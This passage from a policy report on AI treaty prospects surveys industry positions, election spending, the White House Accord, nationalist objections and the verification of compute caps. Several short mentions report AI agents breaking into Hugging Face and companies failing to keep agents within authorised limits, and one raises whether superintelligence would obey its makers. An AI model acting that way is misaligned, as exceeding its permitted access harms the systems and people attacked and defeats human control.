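The steps need not happen in this order, but only the third would require an agreement with China. Amodei would also keep restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation that would include limits on how far AI may improve itself. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic, which probably favours regulation more than any other leading company, would therefore have reason to oppose a prohibition like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. It might also object if American negotiators offered Beijing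 more chips in return for limits.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would let in evaluators on the same terms, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the proposal, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public without restricting training.

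Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and he asked for common tests, ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and a system of incident notices, according to Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating*. The weapons ban would barely affect companies, because they already forbid that use. Common tests would burden them more, especially if a foreign government could see the results. Press accounts of the session do not report either man asking for a cap on training.

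Altman had supported international oversight before. In May 2023 he, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The next month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. A company risks less by endorsing an agency that may exist one day than by accepting a law that legislators are about to pass, so even a sincere endorsement is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a finished treaty.

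### Meta, Nvidia and the open-model companies

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act applies in 27 countries, so the code is one of the few cases where companies have had to choose whether to cooperate with detailed international rules on frontier models.

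After Amodei's September essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. He seems to accept that a company should sometimes wait, but to want each company to decide for itself when, which would leave little role for an international agreement on the pace of development.

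Nvidia has not set out a detailed position on an AI treaty, but it has fought rules that a treaty might rely on. In January 2025 it publicly attacked a Biden administration rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In August that year, while Congress was considering a bill to make advanced chips report their location, Nvidia published a statement against building "kill switches" or hidden access into its products, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In December it offered customers optional software that can show where a chip is. Nvidia may therefore object less to verification technology than to being legally required to include it, but a treaty could hardly rely on software that chip owners can choose not to install.

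The companies also disagree over open models. Shortly before the employees' letter, much of the industry signed a letter defending open-weight models, but Willison noted that Anthropic did not. Anthropic said it had never advocated banning them, but warned that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. At the Security Council, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the biggest risk was an imbalance of power between those who have powerful AI and everyone else, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He saw open models as part of the remedy, and he supported stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. Anthropic also wants such standards, so companies that would disagree over a limit on releases could still support an incident-reporting agreement.

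### Drafting a treaty around companies

The Framework Convention produced the clearest dispute over whether an AI treaty should bind private companies. Governments did most of the visible arguing. The United States wanted the treaty to cover public authorities and to let each state choose whether to extend it to companies. The news site Euractiv reported in early 2024 that Britain, Canada and Japan supported the American position. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies, as the AI Act does.

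Under the compromise in Article 3, the treaty's full duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, but can change the declaration later.

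A private bank might use AI to reject loan applications. In a country that applies the full obligations to companies, a rejected applicant whose rights were seriously affected must be able to get information about the system and challenge the decision. Another country could publish guidance for banks, declare this an appropriate measure and also claim to comply, even though the applicant would gain no new right.

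In an open letter in early 2024, civil-society groups had asked the negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject broad exemptions for national security. When the treaty opened for signature that September, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law said its principles were so broad and so full of caveats that they might be hard to enforce. She also called the lighter scrutiny of companies a disappointing double standard. Defenders of the compromise could answer that the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, might not have signed a stricter text. The concession did help persuade the United States to sign, but it has not ratified the treaty.

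It is much less clear how far companies influenced the American position. The US government had its own reason to want an exemption, since the country had no general AI law and a duty to regulate companies might have required Congress to pass one. At American request, the negotiators moved the drafting into a group that excluded civil-society observers, which made it harder to trace who had asked for what. US lobbying reports don't help much, because companies have to disclose which issues they lobbied on but not which side they took.

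Technology companies have lobbied more openly over trade agreements. The agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 forbids governments from requiring companies to hand over a program's source code before they can sell it, except in a specific investigation or similar proceeding. In October 2023 the United States stopped pressing for a similar rule in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate, and technology trade groups protested. So companies may welcome a treaty when it restricts what governments can do to them. Their reaction to trade rules is poor evidence of how they would react to inspections or a training cap, though inspectors might need to see some of the secrets that the source-code rule protects.

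Much more evidence exists on how companies respond to domestic law. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, while Anthropic decided after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models. Making this argument does not commit a company to supporting federal rules when Congress drafts them, let alone an international agreement.

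### Election money

In the 2026 midterms, AI companies and investors spent heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not give directly to candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, wants a federal framework in place of state AI laws, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. Meta set up its own committee, partly to oppose state regulation.

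| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The sums raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reviewed federal filings before the election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes the first sum, $125 million, to the Leading the Future network's own accounting for the second half of 2025, but reports that the network's main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which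 uses Public First's own figure for the group's total. Two of Leading the Future's 48 races still had no declared winner.

Leading the Future's candidates won more often (85 per cent against 59 per cent), but the group gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so contested races are more informative. In a Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million for him, and he still lost. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the sum at $4.8 million and attributes it to a closely linked committee.

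Winning candidates do not always adopt their donors' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. It also backed Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who called for "federal guardrails".

The Bores campaign lost the group support among its own backers. Brockman had already given $25 million that year and planned to give as much again, but NDTV Profit reports that he backed out after heavy criticism from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Frontier companies depend on researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, so staff may be able to restrain a company's politics in ways outside critics cannot. By late October, both networks had mostly withdrawn from campaigning. An Intercept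 analysis cited by HR NEWS found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

None of this spending was about a treaty. Gold describes one early Leading the Future advertisement that promised technology investment in the race to beat China and did not mention AI. Still, opponents of an agreement could use the same donors and advertisements, and they would need fewer senators to block a treaty than to block a bill.

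### When companies offer their own rules

Companies can also try to make binding rules look unnecessary by adopting voluntary ones. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Here the phrase "super intelligence" means AI in general. The companies promised four layers of checks:

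- controls to monitor what models can do and to stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee to receive reports and see that the company fixes problems

The signatories also agreed to meet to set common standards, and said it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Trump called the accord "self-policing" and "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The heads of Microsoft and AMD, another chip maker, attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

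The Accord does not limit the size or speed of training, and no court can enforce it, but it could still reduce demand for stronger rules. In experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the effect carries over to AI, an accord that most of the leading American companies have signed could considerably protect them from legislation.

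The Accord could also make legislation easier. Its outside auditors resemble the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants a law to require, and companies that already work with such auditors can't easily claim that the requirement is impossible. Zuckerberg, who opposed a coordinated slowdown, praised the Accord as "a significant positive step". His support suggests that companies that disagree about the pace of development can accept the same audits, though perhaps only because the audits are voluntary.

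For an international agreement, the main problem is who employs the auditors. American voters might accept a report from a firm that OpenAI had hired, but Chinese officials would have little reason to trust it, and American officials would doubt a report from an auditor chosen by a Chinese company. The Accord could give both countries practice in checking models, but they would still have to agree on inspectors they both trust.

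### The industry's objections

Many companies argue that limits would delay medical and economic benefits. Amodei wants a slower pace but still expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and some people would die waiting for those cures if development slowed. Researchers who want to prevent superintelligence accept that an agreement would mean giving up useful systems and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think the risk of catastrophe is worse.

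A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose safe AI would bring the same benefit every year for 50 years, and a disaster at the start would destroy all of it. A one-year delay gives up 2 per cent of the benefit, so it is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about two percentage points. Counting the lives a disaster would take strengthens the case for delay. But a delay is less useful if nobody knows how to use the extra time, which is why Amodei opposed a pause in 2023. He now thinks an extra year or two would help a lot, because researchers can now study dangerous behaviour that earlier models were too weak to show.

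Limits that only some companies obey could also leave the careful ones behind without reducing the risk. This is a good argument against a rule for one country or company, but a weaker one against an agreement that binds them all. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected the premise at the Security Council, saying the race "is the product of choices" by the companies themselves, according to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman partly agreed, saying that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. OpenAI did pause some model training after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reports. But a short pause after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than years of restraint, and the company could end it whenever it liked.

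A related complaint is that nobody can check whether the rules are being followed. This objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but it is much harder to tell what the chips are doing or whether a small team has discovered a better algorithm. Evaluators inside the company could answer some of these questions, which is why Amodei treats them as the basis for everything else. Verification also depends on companies' cooperation, so those that keep inspectors out and refuse to build monitoring into chips contribute to the problem they complain about. Their worry that inspectors could leak trade secrets is legitimate, and an agreement would need to limit what inspectors can see and punish leaks.

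### Do leading companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Critics of regulation often suspect that leading companies support it to protect themselves. Andreessen made this case in a 2023 essay, using the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". When an American county banned the sale of alcohol, Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competition. In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and executives who would profit from a cartel are the bootleggers. He also invests in AI companies that regulation could hold back.

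Compliance costs can have this effect even if nobody intends it. If audits and evaluators cost $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on them, while one with $1 billion would spend 10 per cent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He allowed that Amodei's concern might be genuine but did not think the industry should police itself.

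Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This helps start-ups that stay small more than those that try to catch up, which face the full cost of complying just as they become serious rivals. Regulators could ease this burden by charging fees that rise with revenue or by paying for the audits themselves.

Some of Amodei's proposals would also hurt Anthropic. Limits on using AI to build better AI would apply first to the companies that do it most, and Amodei describes Anthropic as trying to lead the field. A company that only wanted to exclude rivals would have asked for expensive licences without proposing limits on its own research. A self-interested company can still be right about a danger, so its motive doesn't show whether a rule is good, but it is a reason to have someone else write the details.

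China's government could make the same accusation against the United States. The state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge has some basis in Amodei's essay, which presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the United States' lead. That promise may help win over American companies and senators, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a good reason to reject the proposal.

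## Why do nationalists oppose AI agreements, and which do they accept?

Nationalists, meaning here people who put their own country's interests and self-rule ahead of international cooperation, do not reject every agreement with other countries. Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). But in the same speech he boasted of more than 20 trade agreements (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). Four days earlier, his administration had signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine other countries.

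Nationalists make three arguments against agreements on frontier AI. The sovereignty argument is that a foreign body would rule over citizens who never elected it. The distrust argument is that the rival country would cheat, and the advantage argument is that the leading country would throw away its lead. Answering one objection can strengthen another. For example, an agency with strong powers to inspect data centres would make cheating harder but give foreigners more power over American companies.

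### Sovereignty

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation to the New Delhi summit in February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that AI governance "must be local" because people in different places have different needs. He also warned that centralised control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.

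Kratsios told other governments to avoid international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, this rules out almost every agreement, because an agreement that is more than symbolic takes away some freedom to act. The United States is less strict in practice. At the same summit, it joined 91 countries and organisations in endorsing the voluntary Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

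Local rules make sense for many uses of AI. A school in Bihar and a hospital in Ohio have different problems, and voters can replace legislators who get the rules wrong. The case for local rules is weaker for dangers that cross borders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could perhaps have attacked a hospital in Kenya, whose patients have no vote on how the United States regulates OpenAI. For a country without frontier companies, a treaty could increase self-government by giving it some say in decisions that others now make alone. Americans would give up more, so the sovereignty argument is stronger in the United States than in most of the world.

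How much control a government would give up depends on the agreement's terms. A government that promises to cap training runs keeps more control than one that lets an international agency lower the cap later, and admitting foreign inspectors is a further concession. Trump accepted outside judgement in his 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which lets panels of arbitrators decide whether a member has broken it. During Joe Biden's presidency, one panel ruled against the United States over car parts. The ruling gave Mexico and Canada the right to retaliate, but nobody could force the United States to comply, and it did not change its policy.

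An agreement would best answer the sovereignty argument if its limits changed only with each member's consent, national authorities enforced them, and members could leave. Inspections are harder to reconcile with sovereignty. Under its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States can keep nuclear inspectors away from sites of direct importance to national security. American senators would probably want the same exception for AI, and China would want it too, but the exception would make it easy to hide a training run in a military data centre.

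### Distrust

In January 2020 Trump signed a trade deal in which China agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. The economist Chad Bown later calculated that China had bought less than 60 per cent of the total it had committed to, though the pandemic explains part of the gap. The shortfall could be seen in public trade figures, without inspectors, but the United States had no penalty that worked. Verification can reveal cheating, but a government still needs a response that hurts its rival enough to matter.

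Detecting a secret training run is easier for large runs than for small ones. Suppose a country trains a model over 100 days on Nvidia H100 chips, at 40 per cent of their peak speed, and each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A rough calculation gives these figures:

| Size of the secret run | Chips needed | Power | American homes using as much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 300 |
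| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 3,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 30,000 |

Satellite images and electricity records have a good chance of revealing the largest secret training sites, unless the country spreads the work over several places. A site for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban new training, would fit inside an ordinary office building. People who say that China could hide violations are therefore largely right about the strictest proposal, but much less right about a cap near the level of the biggest models.

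Counting chips could help with smaller runs, but inspectors would start without knowing how many chips existed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks if someone used them all together.

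Inspectors must also learn what the chips in a known data centre are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that states could eventually do this by combining security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Governments can therefore probably catch a large and careless violator now, but they cannot assure a sceptical senator that they would catch someone who hides violations carefully.

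Chinese officials also have reasons for distrust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track or disable them. Nvidia denied it, but the episode suggests that Beijing would not accept monitoring hardware designed solely by an American company. Engineers from both countries would have to be able to take the devices apart, which would also teach hackers from both countries something about them.

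The Trump administration does not always insist on proof of compliance. It accepted Xi Jinping's word on human control of military AI without announcing any way to check it, although China could be very tempted to cheat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The administration probably accepted the promise because the understanding is so vague that neither army expects to give up much, though it may trust Xi on this subject.

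### Advantage

Americans who want their country to win the AI race have a reason to reject a treaty that would pause development, even if perfect inspections showed that China was complying. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said on 13 September, according to Common Dreams. He added that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders had urged him to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

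Winning the AI race can mean several things. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, listed three races he wants the United States to win: making the best technology, making American systems the default around the world, and securing the supply chains behind them. A cap on training would restrain only the first. American companies could still sell more of their existing models, so officials who care most about market share would lose less from a cap than those who care most about capability. The administration already trades these goals against each other by letting Nvidia sell China some advanced chips under licence.

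As with rival companies, a cap would hurt the leader more than a freeze would. Suppose American models are eight months ahead, and a treaty caps both countries at a level that American companies will reach in four months. Chinese companies will reach it in 12, ending the American lead. If the treaty instead freezes both countries at their current levels, the United States stays ahead for as long as the freeze lasts, but China has little reason to sign. The actual lead may be about this long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to 2025.

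Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent for refusing a freeze. In 2020 the Trump administration pressed China to join arms-control talks with Russia. Chinese officials declined because their arsenal was far smaller, and one said China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level.

The case for a cap depends partly on whether the winner of the race could control what it built. People who expect superintelligence to obey its makers see a race for enormous power, but if it would not obey them, finishing first gains the winner nothing and may kill everyone, including its own citizens. Evidence about control would therefore do the most to change a nationalist's mind. A lead looks less valuable when companies repeatedly fail to keep their own agents within authorised limits, and it would look more valuable if they could reliably control much more capable models.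 Such evidence may not settle the matter, because whoever is ahead can always hope to solve the control problem just before reaching the dangerous level.

Common Dreams reports that Chang Jun Yan, a specialist in military studies in Singapore, told the BBC that a deal to slow AI was "next to impossible" because each government treats AI as a core security interest. His view assumes that security means staying ahead of rivals. Governments have restricted weapons they considered vital once they came to fear an unrestrained arms race more than parity with their rivals. By then, though, they had usually tested these weapons and knew their effects.

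### How nationalist parties voted on an AI treaty

On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, to approve the EU joining the Council of Europe treaty on AI. Most of the Parliament's nationalists sit in three groups: Patriots for Europe, which includes France's National Rally and Hungary's Fidesz; Europe of Sovereign Nations, which includes the Alternative for Germany; and the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), which includes Brothers of Italy and Poland's Law and Justice.

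| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots for Europe | 0 | 56 | 7 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3 | 11 | 63 |
| Members outside any group | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| The Left | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Centre-right, Socialist, liberal and Green groups | 396 | 0 | 0 |

The three nationalist groups cast 92 of the 101 votes against and only three votes in favour. No member of any other group voted against. But 70 nationalists abstained, so the ECR, whose leading parties have more often sought influence inside EU institutions, seems open to persuasion, unlike the other two groups.

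The roll call doesn't record why people voted as they did, so their reasons have to be inferred. Distrust of a rival can hardly be one of them, because China is not a party to the Convention and the text contains no arms-control promise that a rival could break. Concern about competitive advantage explains a little more, since someone might fear that any further commitment would burden European companies. But EU Monitor notes that the EU will apply the Convention only through its existing laws, so it adds almost nothing to those companies' duties.

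The remaining explanation is sovereignty, though the foreign body that nationalists objected to may have been the EU itself. The EU joined the agreement in place of its member states, which strengthened its claim to speak for them abroad. European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) would not have reassured them. The two members who wrote it wanted other countries to adopt the EU's approach, and politicians who think Brussels already has too much power are unlikely to want its rules to spread. Many nationalists also resent the migration rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, which the Council of Europe oversees.

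Nationalists have voted for some AI rules. When the Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, 41 of the 53 voting members of Identity and Democracy, then the main far-right group, supported it, as did 38 of the 59 voting ECR members, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Only one Identity and Democracy member voted against it. The AI Act binds companies directly and allows fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches, while the Convention has no penalties of its own. If nationalists objected mainly to the burden of regulation, they would have opposed the AI Act more strongly than the Convention.

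Nationalists' votes on the AI Act and the Convention are hard to compare. Europeans elected a new Parliament in June 2024, and Identity and Democracy then broke up, with members moving to the Patriots and to Europe of Sovereign Nations. Many politicians on the right also turned against EU technology rules in the two years between the votes, as worries about European competitiveness grew. A nationalist who had come to regret supporting the AI Act might vote against the Convention simply because it endorsed the same approach.

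Being in government does not explain the votes well either. In the committee vote that January, which went 77 to 19 with eight abstentions, Jaroslav Bžoch of the Czech governing party ANO abstained while 11 other Patriots voted no. Three members of Brothers of Italy, which led the Italian government, also abstained. But a member of Fidesz, which governed Hungary at the time, voted against, as did a member of Slovakia's governing party, Smer. A member of Poland's Law and Justice, which was in opposition, abstained.

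Nationalists were far too few to stop the Convention. Excluding abstentions, 82 per cent of members voted for it, enough to pass even under the US Senate's two-thirds rule. A stricter agreement that also needed ratification by all 27 member states would be more vulnerable, because a single nationalist government with a parliamentary majority could block it. Weakening the terms alone would be unlikely to win that government's consent, since 81 nationalists voted against the Convention even though it changed almost nothing, and no member of their two groups voted for it.

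### Agreements that pass the nationalists' tests

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 shows what the Trump administration likes in an AI agreement. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed it with the United States. The signatories agreed to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains rely on, according to VOA (2026). They also called for coordinated action against "economic coercion".

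None of these commitments puts an agency above the United States, depends on a promise from China or slows an American company. The declaration is meant to help the United States stay ahead. Its ten signatories all belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group founded in December 2025 to make AI supply chains less dependent on suppliers that might use their position as leverage. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that the group had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by June 2026, and that critics call it non-binding and centred on the United States. The US government may well see both features as advantages.

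These agreements limit the sovereignty of America's partners more than America's own. Stopping chip smuggling could require Singapore or the Emirates to police their own traders for the sake of an American policy towards China. Kratsios told such countries that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, and promised that with American infrastructure "it's yours". But an Indian nationalist might remember that the Biden administration put India in a second tier for access to AI exports, which Kratsios himself complained about. Helberg warned that America's opponents use dependency "as a leash", and countries that buy American chips and models could reasonably worry that America would do the same.

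Setting the three objections against agreements the administration has faced gives a rough pattern:

| Agreement | Outside body over US developers | Depends on China's word | Costs the US its lead | Trump administration's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | Hardly | No | Declined |
| Delhi Declaration, 2026 | No | Hardly | No | Endorsed |
| San Francisco Declaration | No | No | No | Signed |
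| US–China incident channel | No | Yes, for honest warnings | No | Agreed |
| Understanding on military AI | No | Yes | Possibly | Agreed, without a written text |
| Compute cap set with an international agency | Yes | Yes | Probably | None proposed to it formally, but "globalist regulation" describes it well |

Reliance on China's word has not by itself stopped the administration from accepting an agreement. Every agreement it accepted left American companies free to train what they liked. The Paris statement did too, yet the administration rejected it. Neither legal force nor any of the three objections easily explains why it rejected Paris but accepted Delhi. Wording and political fashion probably mattered. Kratsios praised the summits for moving away from safety, but complained that the United Nations' AI dialogue still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

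Trump has even proposed international verification in an area where the United States has little to lose. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme more than 50 years ago, so better enforcement would mainly constrain others. The United States could also have little to lose from a ban on using AI to make such weapons, but it would have more to lose from a limit on training general-purpose models.

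### China's objections and proposals

Chinese officials talk about global cooperation far more than American officials do. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. An American nationalist will see an agency based in a rival country as proof that international AI agreements threaten American sovereignty.

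The Chinese government combines these proposals with nationalist complaints. In September 2026 the Commerce Ministry said that American accusations against China were further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" and trying to monopolise computing power. Days later, after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation, and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Common Dreams reports both statements. When the San Francisco Declaration appeared, VOA paraphrased another spokesperson, Mao Ning, as saying that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in the sector.

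These complaints, like the Global Times' attack on Amodei's proposal, are the advantage argument made from the side that is behind. They are easier to believe because American officials restrict China's access to chips and openly say they mean to win. But Beijing can also use them to dismiss a real safety concern without answering it, and the chip restrictions would not make an uncontrollable model built by a Chinese company any safer.

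China's version of global governance also protects sovereignty. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for countries to respect one another's sovereignty and for every state to have an equal right to develop AI. It supports the United Nations and common standards, but it does not propose a cap on Chinese models or foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. Neither government has offered to limit its own companies, so the two are closer on this point than their speeches suggest.

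Nationalism has not kept China from accepting international inspections. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has received hundreds of them since 1997. That treaty requires every member, including the United States, to give up the same weapons, so China did not have to accept a permanent disadvantage to join. Equal treatment in an AI agreement could make Beijing more willing to accept inspections, but it would reduce support in Washington if it meant easing chip controls.

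### Nationalists who want superintelligence banned

Some of Trump's supporters think his government is protecting the wrong people. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and now a political podcast host, signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Glenn Beck, another conservative broadcaster, also signed, as did Democrats and prominent computer scientists.

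People on the right disagree about who threatens the nation. Investors and officials who favour faster development see China as the main threat and treat American AI companies as national assets. Populists such as Bannon also fear those companies, which they accuse of replacing workers and taking power from ordinary people. A word like "globalist" can therefore refer to different opponents. Trump uses it against foreign regulators, but populists have long used it against executives they think are loyal to their shareholders around the world.

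Someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence has no reason to protect a lead in building it, but may still oppose an agreement out of distrust. Bannon has been one of the fiercest American critics of the Chinese Communist Party, and the statement he signed did not mention a treaty with Beijing or say who would enforce a prohibition. He could want the US government to shut down superintelligence projects at home and still denounce a deal that relied on Xi to do the same.

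Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced bills in 2025 that reflect both halves of this position. One, written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Another would cut most AI trade and research ties between the United States and China. The second bill is better evidence of how Hawley might vote on an agreement with China, though a treaty's supporters could cite the first as evidence that he would accept limits.

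Nationalist politicians might prefer parallel national laws to a treaty. Congress could pass limits that took effect only when American officials certified that China was enforcing equivalent ones, and China could put the matching condition in its own law. Each legislature would make its own rules, and neither country would have to move first. Foreign inspectors might still be necessary, though, because American officials could hardly certify what was happening inside Chinese data centres from public reports alone.

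## What decided earlier ratification fights?

The US Senate approved a ban on chemical weapons in April 1997 and rejected a ban on nuclear tests in October 1999. Both times, Bill Clinton was president, Republicans controlled the Senate, and polls showed that large majorities of Americans favoured the treaty. Public opinion therefore can't explain the difference. The chemical weapons ban had an industry lobbying for it, well-known Republicans on its side and months of bargaining over its terms. The test ban came to a vote within two weeks, with scientists divided over whether the country could do without nuclear tests.

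Fights over arms control and environmental treaties suggest what else can decide whether a treaty is ratified, but there are too few of them to measure how much each cause matters. All the Senate's votes on arms control also came before anyone proposed limits on frontier AI.

### Chemical weapons: an industry in favour

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans countries from making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. The United States gave up little of military value by joining. By the early 1980s the Pentagon had declared about 90 per cent of its stockpile obsolete, and in 1985 Congress told it to destroy those weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

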